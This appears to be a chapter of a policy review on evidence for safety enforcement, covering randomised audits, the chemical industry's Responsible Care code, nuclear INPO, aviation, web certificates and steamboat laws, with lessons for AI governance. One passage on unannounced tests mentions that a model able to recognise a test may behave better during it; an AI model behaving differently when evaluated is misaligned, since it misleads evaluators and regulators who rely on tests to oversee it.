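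The trial shows that buyers can get suppliers to comply with a safety law and that this can modestly improve safety. It had no group in which the state enforced the law, or in which buyers enforced their own standard, so we can't tell whether either would have done better. Deaths were too rare for Boudreau to study, even though the law was a response to a disaster that killed over a thousand people.

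### Volunteers in an AI race

Experiments on AI races have so far used volunteers in place of developers. Fernández Domingos and Han measured players' attitudes to risk before their race experiment and found that these did not predict who would work unsafely. Players whose first choice was unsafe tended to make more unsafe choices later, and players who were behind chose unsafe work more often than those who were ahead. If developers behaved the same way, inspectors would do well to watch companies that were falling behind.

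The evidence about falling behind is fragile, however. In the full statistical analysis, the link between a player's lead and safer choices was barely statistically significant when the researchers accounted for first-round choices, and not significant when they did not. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test how people behave when outsiders would bear the harm. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments test monitoring, liability, commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

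*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on role-playing games about AI development. In these games, cooperation was difficult, and companies raced each other especially when governments left them alone and ignored the risks. The games were not a controlled experiment, so it is unclear whether more government oversight would have slowed the races.

### What carries over to AI

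The field experiments measured harms that happen often. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9.4 per cent fall in injuries, a trial needs roughly 1,600 injuries in each group, even if injuries occur independently. AI developers might record that many minor failures, such as agents deleting the wrong files, but catastrophes are too rare for such a trial. A fall in minor failures would not prove that a catastrophe had become less likely, because a company can get better at preventing file deletions without learning anything about preventing harm from biological weapons.

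A lottery among frontier developers would also not be very informative, because there are too few of them. With six companies, there are only 20 ways to choose three for inspection. Even the clearest result, in which all three inspected companies did better than the other three, would occur by chance one time in 20. Researchers could learn more by randomising within companies, for example by choosing at random which models or which safety tests an outsider will check.

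The findings about auditors probably apply best to AI, because an auditor's conflict of interest does not depend on how common the harm is. An evaluator who hopes for another contract from an AI developer has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat, even if formal rules protect the evaluator's independence. Anthropic's suggestion that an agency assign evaluators at random would copy one of the four changes made in Gujarat. Copying the rest would also require a central fund, repeat tests and some reward for accuracy. A government could first try the new terms on a random half of evaluations, as Gujarat did with its plants.

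Repeat tests are harder to use in AI because the standards are less clear. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second laboratory could repeat the reading at the same chimney. But two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If their pay depended on matching each other, they would have a reason to give the conventional answer and not report an unusual danger. Paying for accuracy would work better for narrower questions, such as how often a model obeys a fixed set of harmful requests.

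Unannounced tests are also useful for AI. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls just for that day, while the colleges came without warning. A developer could likewise prepare a model for a scheduled evaluation, and a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it. An evaluator could reduce both problems by checking a random sample of the model's ordinary work, but would need continuing access to the developer's systems.

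## Statistical studies of voluntary safety programmes

The inspectors and auditors in those experiments had the backing of a government agency or a group of large customers. A code that an industry writes for itself is harder to study by experiment, because companies choose whether to join. Researchers therefore compare companies that joined with companies that did not, and use statistics to adjust for other differences between them.

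Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental code, is a useful case because researchers have measured its effect on both accidents and pollution. In its early years, members appear to have had fewer accidents than similar companies, but they did not cut their pollution any faster and may have polluted more.

### What members had to do

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster hurt the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent by 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care safety programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

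*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the programme had six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

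Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Before 2002, the programme required no outside certification and had no penalties for poor performance. The association could expel a member, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to follow the code. A board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on embarrassment, since executives learned at its meetings whose company was behind. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. This could also be a problem for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

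Members did not always meet even the easy requirements. In 1992, a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), only 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated its calls two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the required information.

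### Pollution

King and Lenox used the toxic-release reports that American plants must file with the government. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's releases with the level expected for its size and industry.

The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest. They also polluted more than others in the same industry. This self-selection can bias estimates of the programme's effect. The programme looks more effective than it is if members would have cut pollution anyway, and less effective if they joined because they found pollution hard to reduce.

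In a model that controlled for recorded differences such as size and past emissions, members improved more slowly than non-members. A second model addressed self-selection by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between companies, recorded or not. The effect of membership was not statistically significant in this model, but the estimate relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The estimate for companies was still negative, and it made a large benefit unlikely.

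King and Lenox also checked whether companies began to improve faster after 1990. Non-members' yearly cuts in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. This gap remained when the model compared each company with itself over time. One possible reason is that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme helped to cut non-members' emissions, and comparing the two groups would miss that benefit. The whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period.

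Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with self-selection differently, using instrumental variables. An instrumental variable makes a company more likely to join but affects the harm only through membership. In their example, Dow Chemical is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining costs Dow less because it has to do that work anyway. When it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. Researchers can then compare plants like the one in Louisiana with plants whose owners faced no such pressure elsewhere.

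Suppose that 20 per cent of plants are in the programme without pressure elsewhere and 60 per cent are in it with such pressure, and that plants with the pressure pollute 4 per cent more on average. If membership is the only reason for the difference, it raises a plant's pollution by 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 per cent. The same kind of division turned the effect of being chosen in OSHA's lottery into the effect of an inspection.

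The published version of the study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline. An earlier draft, covering 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms, found that air pollution relative to plant size rose by 7 to 9 per cent in some estimates and did not clearly change in others. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that members cut their pollution more than similar companies on average.

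The method fails if pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana other than through the programme. If Dow's engineers carried cleaner processes from one plant to the other, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting reduction to the programme, so this error cannot explain an increase. But if Dow moved its dirtiest work to Louisiana, the programme would appear to have caused an increase that it had not.

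Membership itself might also increase pollution. King and Lenox suggest that outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all of them display the same badge. A company that joins to escape criticism can then make less effort than before.

### Accidents

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, found a much better result for accidents. It covered 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Using an instrumental variable, it estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. Another method, matching, gave an estimate of only 0.66.

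Matching compares members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics and so seemed equally likely to be in the programme. It can't account for unrecorded differences, such as badly worn pipes. The instrumental variable was the regulatory pressure a company faced over pollution, which affected its decision to join but should not have affected accidents directly.

If that assumption is right, the gap between 2.99 and 0.66 may mean that the companies that joined were more dangerous than their data suggested. Matching would then compare them with safer companies and understate the programme's effect. The gap may also arise because the two methods measure effects on different companies. An instrumental variable measures the effect on companies whose decision to join depended on regulatory pressure, and these may have benefited more than others.

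The assumption could also be wrong. A company under pressure over pollution may replace leaking valves and train its staff better, which prevents accidents whether or not it joins a programme. If the same pressure also led companies to join, the programme would get credit for preventing accidents that the regulator had prevented.

The larger estimate is hard to believe. If 2.99 accidents are 69.3 per cent of the total, members would otherwise have had 2.99 ÷ 0.693 = 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year. Li and colleagues used the same definition and found 150 accidents in 21,741 plant-years between 1995 and 2010, or about 0.7 per 100. Accidents may have been more common in the earlier years, but probably not six times as common.

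Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also estimated that membership prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants when they counted only accidents that involved process safety or violations of the programme's codes. A programme can prevent more accidents of one kind than it prevents in total only if it causes accidents of other kinds.

The smaller estimate is more plausible, and the effect would still be considerable. Members had about 0.8 accidents per 100 plants a year in the later data. If their rate was similar earlier and the programme prevented another 0.66, it cut their accidents by nearly half. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value this reduction at $180 million a year. Their presentation of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, puts the industry's yearly losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion.

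The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found that membership had no significant effect on accidents. They suggest that the programme worked only in its early years and for its early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up. An OSHA standard for preventing chemical accidents, introduced in 1992, may have helped non-members catch up, since it applied to them as well as to members.

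### Whether companies cut only the harms that hurt them

One explanation for the contrast is that companies reduce the harms that also hurt them and neglect those that fall on others. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, wreck its equipment, stop production and lower its share price. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, most of them at chemical plants. On average, the responsible company's share price fell by about 1 per cent within five days, and an employee's death lowered it by roughly another 2.6 per cent. Toxic releases mostly harm people who live nearby, and may cost the company little unless a regulator or a campaign group takes an interest. The six-company example predicts the same pattern.

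Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, however, because non-members also lose money when their plants explode. If members did better, the programme must have given them something extra, such as practical knowledge or pressure from other members. It also offered both for pollution, apparently without success. Perhaps members applied the knowledge only where it saved them money, but none of these studies recorded how they used it.

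The comparison between the two harms is also imperfect. The accident studies counted deaths and injuries among workers, so they do not show whether the programme protected neighbours from explosions or gas leaks. A better test would compare accidents that hurt only people inside the plant with those that spread beyond it. The two studies also used partly different instrumental variables, which may account for some of the contrast. The evidence from the early years fits the explanation but does not prove it. If the explanation is right, a voluntary code for AI developers would do more to stop agents from deleting customers' files than to stop criminals from using a model against a hospital.

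### Shared reputation

Bhopal also gave chemical companies a reason to care about one another's accidents. Barnett and King measured how an accident at one company affected the share prices of others with plants in the same line of business. Before Bhopal, those share prices fell by about 0.3 per cent after an average accident. The average fall was about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible once the programme existed.

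The time since the Bhopal disaster did not explain the change, which counts against the idea that memories of it had faded. When an accident happened at a member's plant, the programme reduced the damage to other companies. It protected members no better than non-members from accidents elsewhere, so companies that stayed out got the same benefit without contributing.

Barnett and King think the programme worked by giving people information. Members held thousands of plant tours and met local officials, and the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager reported being less afraid of an Exxon plant after touring it and learning how much testing and monitoring went on there. Such openness can be valuable to people who live near a plant. But share prices measure harm to investors, and a programme can calm investors and neighbours without making any plant safer.

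Publicity can even weaken the reason for cooperating. In the six-company example, the safety measure paid off only because an accident at one company also hurt the other five. If a publicity campaign prevented that damage to the others, each company would save only the $5 million from its own measure, and would lose money by taking it even if everyone else did the same. King and Lenox similarly argue that a trade association, unlike a fishing community, can protect its members by changing how the public sees them.

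### Outside certification

The association approved mandatory outside certification in 2002. Members had to obtain it between 2005 and 2007 and renew it every three years. Researchers could therefore compare the change in members' records after 2005 with the change among non-members over the same period. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups, but it assumes that their records would have followed similar trends without the certification requirement.

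In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. But serious accidents are so rare that a study could easily miss a moderate benefit. In the larger sample of their 2014 paper, members had only about 55 accidents in 16 years. A study of that size would probably not have detected a one-third reduction in members' accidents from certification.

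Pollution is easier to study because plants report it every year. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li and colleagues had suggested in 2014 that certification helps where a programme is otherwise failing, because an early draft of the study had found a reduction. The published result no longer supports that idea.

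The result may have been disappointing because the certifiers checked companies' management practices, and the programme had no target for how much pollution those practices should prevent. In Gujarat, auditors measured the pollution itself, and a regulator punished the worst offenders. An auditor who checks only whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework would be working more like the chemical certifiers than the Gujarat auditors.

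Evidence on other voluntary programmes is mixed. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their environmental performance, but these plants had chosen certification and some may have been improving already. In the 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Several studies found that the programme reduced pollution, while others found no effect or no reduction in several key industries.

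### Legal pressure

King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary programme may need well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties, and noted that the nuclear industry's safety body was backed by a federal regulator. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied a programme in which a regulator, the EPA, was closely involved and plants committed to policing their own compliance with the law. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that these plants had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then watched them less closely. The evidence of improvement was strong for plants with good compliance records, but the researchers found no such improvement among plants with worse records.

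A later paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), examined which plants kept their commitments. Plants were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

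Regulators often inspect companies less as a reward for joining a voluntary scheme. These findings suggest that regulators should do so only for companies with a good compliance record, and should keep watching the others after they join. That would be difficult for AI at first, because laws for frontier developers are so new that few companies have much of a record.

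## Industries that organised their own safety: nuclear power, aviation and web certificates

In its early years, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no outside inspectors and no penalties for poor performance. American nuclear operators, airlines and browser makers built arrangements with stronger enforcement, and the evidence that these made people safer is better. But no one assigned companies to these arrangements at random, so we have to judge each case by how the arrangement worked and what else changed at the same time.

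### Nuclear power

In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The companies that ran America's other reactors saw that one operator's accident could ruin them all, making them "hostages of each other", a phrase that Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes from a book about the industry. Later that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that sets standards above the legal minimum and inspects plants against them. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which includes a chapter by INPO, gives INPO's budget as about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues.

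INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. Many of the evaluators work for other operators, which lend staff to INPO for up to two years or send them for a single visit. They watch the plant at work and put its control-room crews through simulated emergencies. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced) and tells the company's chief executive the result in person. The scores grew out of a meeting of chief executives in 1983, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The detailed findings are confidential, but an official at one operator told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives at INPO "are really challenged by their peers" about their results and their plans to improve.

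If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. By 2007 it had never needed to, but the threat is serious because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members. The insurer also uses INPO's evaluation reports in setting premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more to insure even if it never has an accident.

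The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, enforces the law separately from INPO and can revoke a plant's licence. If INPO learns of a violation that the company has not reported, it must make sure the NRC learns of it too. Trout cites a case in which INPO needed the regulator's help and leaked damaging information about a plant owner to the NRC, which led to the dismissal of two top executives.

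Operators' records improved enormously. The best-known measure is the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns, or scrams, which happen when a reactor's safety system detects a problem. Most of these figures come from the industry's trade body, in NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020):

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of unplanned automatic shutdowns | 7.3 in 1980 | 0 in 2000 |
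| Unplanned shutdowns at all US reactors | 285 in 1988 | 44 in 2018 |
| Median share of possible output that plants could deliver | 62.7% in 1980 | 91.1% in 2000, above 93% in 2024 |

INPO also reported in 2007 that workers' radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. But scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

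A scram is a warning sign that harms nobody by itself, and fewer scrams should mean fewer chances for a serious accident. NEI, using the NRC's risk models, estimates that fewer such events and more reliable equipment cut the risk at a range of plants by a factor of three to seven. But scrams are expensive. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that recovering from even a very simple one costs roughly $10 million. Operators therefore had a commercial reason to prevent scrams, as chemical companies did to prevent explosions. This makes the figures poor evidence that companies will pay to prevent harm that falls only on their neighbours.

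The absence of another meltdown is harder to interpret. A hundred reactors running for 40 years give 4,000 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one in 1,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 2 per cent. At one in 10,000 it would be 67 per cent, and at one in 100,000 it would be 96 per cent. The clean record therefore makes a high risk very unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether the plants are fairly safe or extremely safe.

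### INPO or the regulator

The government also changed its methods after Three Mile Island. The NRC now keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, requires immediate notice of serious events and pays more attention to human error. Every plant came under INPO's evaluations and tighter federal oversight within the same few years, so no group of plants had one without the other.

NEI credits the operators, the NRC and INPO together. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, gives most of the credit to INPO because its inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO therefore probably contributed something of its own, but this evidence doesn't show how it would have fared without the NRC. Trout reports an argument that a constant threat of more regulation keeps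 the private system going.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture and had every other plant study the case. Yet INPO said in 2007 that it had not given any plant its lowest score for more than a decade, so Davis-Besse cannot have received it. The NRC had not caught the corrosion in time either.

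A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies started to come out. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. INPO also keeps its evaluations from the public, on the grounds that staff would otherwise be less frank, so people who live near a plant have to trust that somebody is acting on a bad score.

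Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Insurers may eventually push such companies to join. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, which Nieh justifies partly by the industry's strong safety culture. If the agency relied on INPO in this way for new companies too, some of them might not be inspected closely by either organisation.

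### Confidential reports and shared fixes in aviation

A pilot who makes a mistake may be the only person who knows about a hazard, and will probably keep quiet if reporting it could lead to punishment. American aviation therefore has several confidential reporting systems. *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), published by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a crew that landed on a taxiway instead of the runway in 2017. The crew voluntarily reported the mistake and explained that they could see only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the airport could fix it before another crew made the same mistake. The FAA still takes legal action over reckless behaviour and flagrant violations.

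Airlines and aircraft makers began working more closely with the FAA after fatal crashes in 1996. A White House commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). In 1997 the industry and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which combined safety data from many airlines, looked for the largest risks and agreed on fixes. Airlines then adopted the fixes voluntarily, and by 2018 there were more than a hundred of them.

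The same data could show whether a fix worked. Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground, but voluntary reports revealed so many false alarms that pilots were starting to ignore the warnings. Analysts found what triggered the false alarms, CAST agreed on two changes, and pilots then reported fewer false alarms. A single airline might have taken much longer to see the pattern.

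These fixes were voluntary, but FAA inspectors checked whether each airline had considered the risks that CAST identified, and could watch an airline more closely if it had not. The FAA can also end an airline's right to fly.

The FAA says that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measured this risk in full planeloads, so a crash that kills half the people on board counts as a half. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents that add up to 13.9 planeloads, or about 0.6 a year. The long decline is real, but the exact percentage depends heavily on which years the FAA compares, because one crash with no survivors exceeds the average for a whole year.

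The FAA attributes the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". These causes are hard to separate. For example, manufacturers invented terrain warning systems, the FAA made them compulsory for airliners, and CAST made them more reliable. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system of this kind had ever flown into the ground while under its crew's control.

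Private flying, a rough comparison, had a similar joint committee of officials and industry. Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* reports that its fatal accident rate did not improve significantly, while the airlines' rate fell by 74 per cent. Sharing data and agreeing on fixes were evidently not enough. A few dozen airlines can retrain their crews and buy equipment, and the FAA can check that they have, but hundreds of thousands of private pilots are much harder to reach. Private aircraft and flights also differ from those of airlines, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to organisation.

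Shared data is also useless if nobody acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from 2021 to 2024, including 85 serious ones, according to Travel Radar.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. Boeing had installed software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings triggered the software in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors,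 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Boeing had strong long-term reasons to avoid a crash, and the two 737 MAX crashes cost it many billions of dollars. But it was also racing to match a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the expense of extra simulator training. So a company may take a risk that is bad even for itself, especially when the savings are immediate and an accident seems unlikely.

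Neither crash appears in the American figures, because foreign airlines operated both flights. CAST's system was designed mainly to find hazards from airlines' experience, and could do little when a manufacturer played down a fault in a new design. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did. This supports the argument for having several independent decision-makers, though in this case they were governments.

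The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became safer. Delegation failed when the manufacturer had a strong reason to hide something and the regulator could not check. Google's proposal that AI developers certify their own models under government supervision has the same weakness, unless the supervisor has enough experts and access to test the developers' claims itself.

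### How browser makers police web certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital document confirming that the site belongs to the bank. Firms called certificate authorities issue these documents, and each browser has a list of authorities it accepts. In general, any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site, so a careless one endangers even the customers of sites that bought their certificates elsewhere.

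Browser makers and certificate authorities write common rules through the CA/Browser Forum. In *Proactive measures in digital certificate security* (2015), Google's Ryan Sleevi called these rules the foundation for publicly trusted certificates. But each browser maker decides for itself which certificate authorities to trust.

In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to create hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. The main browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days of the discovery, and it was bankrupt within a month.

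Symantec was far larger, and its removal took longer. In January 2017 it emerged that the company had issued certificates for sites whose owners had not asked for them (Böck, 2017, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*). According to gHacks, Google's main complaint was that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were affected, and Symantec strongly objected (CircleID, 2017).

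Google first proposed that its Chrome browser gradually reduce the period for which it accepted Symantec's certificates from 33 months to nine. Chrome would also stop giving Symantec's premium certificates special recognition for at least a year, according to Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017). Under the harsher final plan, Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates in early 2018 and the rest later that year. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that sites keeping the old certificates would stop working properly. By then Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, as The SSL Store (2017) noted.

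Google's power came from Chrome's position as the most widely used browser, not from a statute, because a certificate is worth buying only if visitors' browsers accept it. Google could enforce its decision worldwide with a software update, without first winning a court case. Site owners could buy a certificate elsewhere, so their customers did not have to go without secure websites for long. The punishment also did Google little harm, because browser makers are mostly in a different business from the firms they punish. In the race model of Han and colleagues, by contrast, enforcement among competitors can fail when punishing a cheat slows the honest company too much.

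A browser maker that runs its own certificate authority may not judge competing authorities fairly. Google set up its own in 2017, the year it acted against Symantec. The browser makers' restraint towards Symantec also suggests that very large offenders get more time, since removing Symantec overnight would have broken too many websites.

Removing DigiNotar protected people directly, because browsers stopped accepting its false certificates. It is harder to say how many attacks the threat of removal has prevented, partly because other changes, such as public logs of new certificates, have also made mistakes easier to find. The two cases are good evidence that private sanctions can be severe, but weaker evidence of how much safer they have made the web.

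### How well the conditions fit AI

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power. It argues that industry groups were key to improving safety in both, and that similar groups could use AI companies' expertise without overburdening them. The history supports a role for such groups, but it doesn't show that they would succeed alone, because both industries also had a public agency that could stop a company from operating.

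Frontier AI has fewer companies than INPO's 22 members, which is few enough for a similar industry body. Having few developers also lowers the chance that one of them releases a dangerous system by mistake. If each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging such a system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 23 per cent with five developers and 64 per cent with twenty. But the developers of open models may stay outside any industry body, as most of the reactor start-ups have so far, and the people who modify those models resemble private pilots more than airlines.

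AI companies only partly share a reputation. Trout expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole industry, which would give every developer a reason to police the others. Most American electricity companies had local monopolies in 1979 and lost nothing by helping one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. After a moderate accident at one developer, its customers may simply move to a rival. A catastrophe would probably hurt them all, but they would have to act on that fear before it happened. Trout points out that nuclear operators created INPO only after a major accident, although a 1975 change to the liability law had already made them share the cost of one.

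Failures are also less visible in AI. Reactor scrams are easy to count, and examiners can agree on whether a web certificate is false, but a model may help a criminal without leaving any trace that its developer can see. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a standard of airworthiness, and that models change so fast that testing before release has to keep changing too.

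Incident reporting could help, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no widespread system for it in AI. The Frontier Model Forum says the field's methods for sharing safety information are at an early stage. A pilot who reviewed one proposal in CircleID wants AI to copy an aviation system in which individual reports stay confidential but every pilot can read the lessons. Such a system would reach small developers and outside researchers, whom a members-only system like INPO's would leave out.

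AI also lacks a gatekeeper as effective as a browser. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to serve a careless developer, but the largest of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also build AI models, so they would be punishing a competitor. Doing so jointly could break antitrust law. A developer with its own data centres wouldn't need to rent from them.

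## Industries where safety was made law: steamboats, railways and medicines

The nuclear operators and airlines did much of their own safety work, backed by a regulator. For steamboats, railways and medicines, the US Congress eventually took over more of that work through legislation. The steamboat laws are especially useful evidence because Congress passed a weak law first and then a much stronger one.

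### Two steamboat laws

Steamboats on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers ran on high-pressure boilers, which sometimes burst. In April 1838, the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. That July, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. A boat's owner had to ask a federal judge to appoint an inspector, pay the inspector $5, and have the boilers inspected every six months. The inspector certified that they were "sound and fit for use", but the law didn't define those words. Otherwise, the law relied on the courts, where a burst boiler counted as evidence of the owner's negligence and a crew member whose carelessness killed someone could be sentenced to ten years' hard labour.

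*Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) describes how this failed. Boats passed through many districts, so captains could seek out the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fees. The auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict of interest. Juries would not convict engineers of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Few victims sued, partly because a typical owner could not have paid damages, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

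In August 1852, the U.S. Congress passed a law for passenger steamers. Inspectors now had to test every boiler each year by filling it with water at one and a half times its normal working pressure. Engineers and pilots needed a yearly licence, which the inspectors could revoke. Nine salaried supervising inspectors met at least once a year to make rules and could report negligent local inspectors for dismissal. If a boat failed inspection, its owner could appeal to a supervising inspector but could not take it to another district instead.

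Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled by steamboat on the western rivers, which allows a fair comparison between years with very different traffic. These are averages of their yearly rates, leaving out 1838:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths from explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–30 | 54 | 390 |
| 1831–37 | 19 | 170 |
| 1839–45 | 10 | 78 |
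| 1846–52 | 8 | 98 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

The rate of steamboat explosions roughly halved after the 1838 law, but it had already been falling quickly, and Langlois and colleagues found no separate effect of that law. The 1852 law does appear to have made a difference, as there were 77 per cent fewer explosions per mile in 1853 than expected from the earlier trend. By 1860 the gap had shrunk to 42 per cent, so the law may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

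Official figures quoted by Mashaw put all steamboat deaths on the western rivers at 1,571 in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after. The earlier number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if we halve the earlier number to allow for this, deaths fell by about 60 per cent while traffic grew.

Better technology is the main rival explanation. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed water to the boilers stopped with the engine while the fires kept burning. Just before 1852, many boats installed a separate pump that kept running. Glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends were also spreading. Langlois and colleagues checked the timing by rerunning their analysis as if the law had begun in other years. They found no significant drop from 1848 or 1850, and weaker drops from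 1854 and 1856. This pattern fits an effect of the law better than a gradual spread of new equipment.

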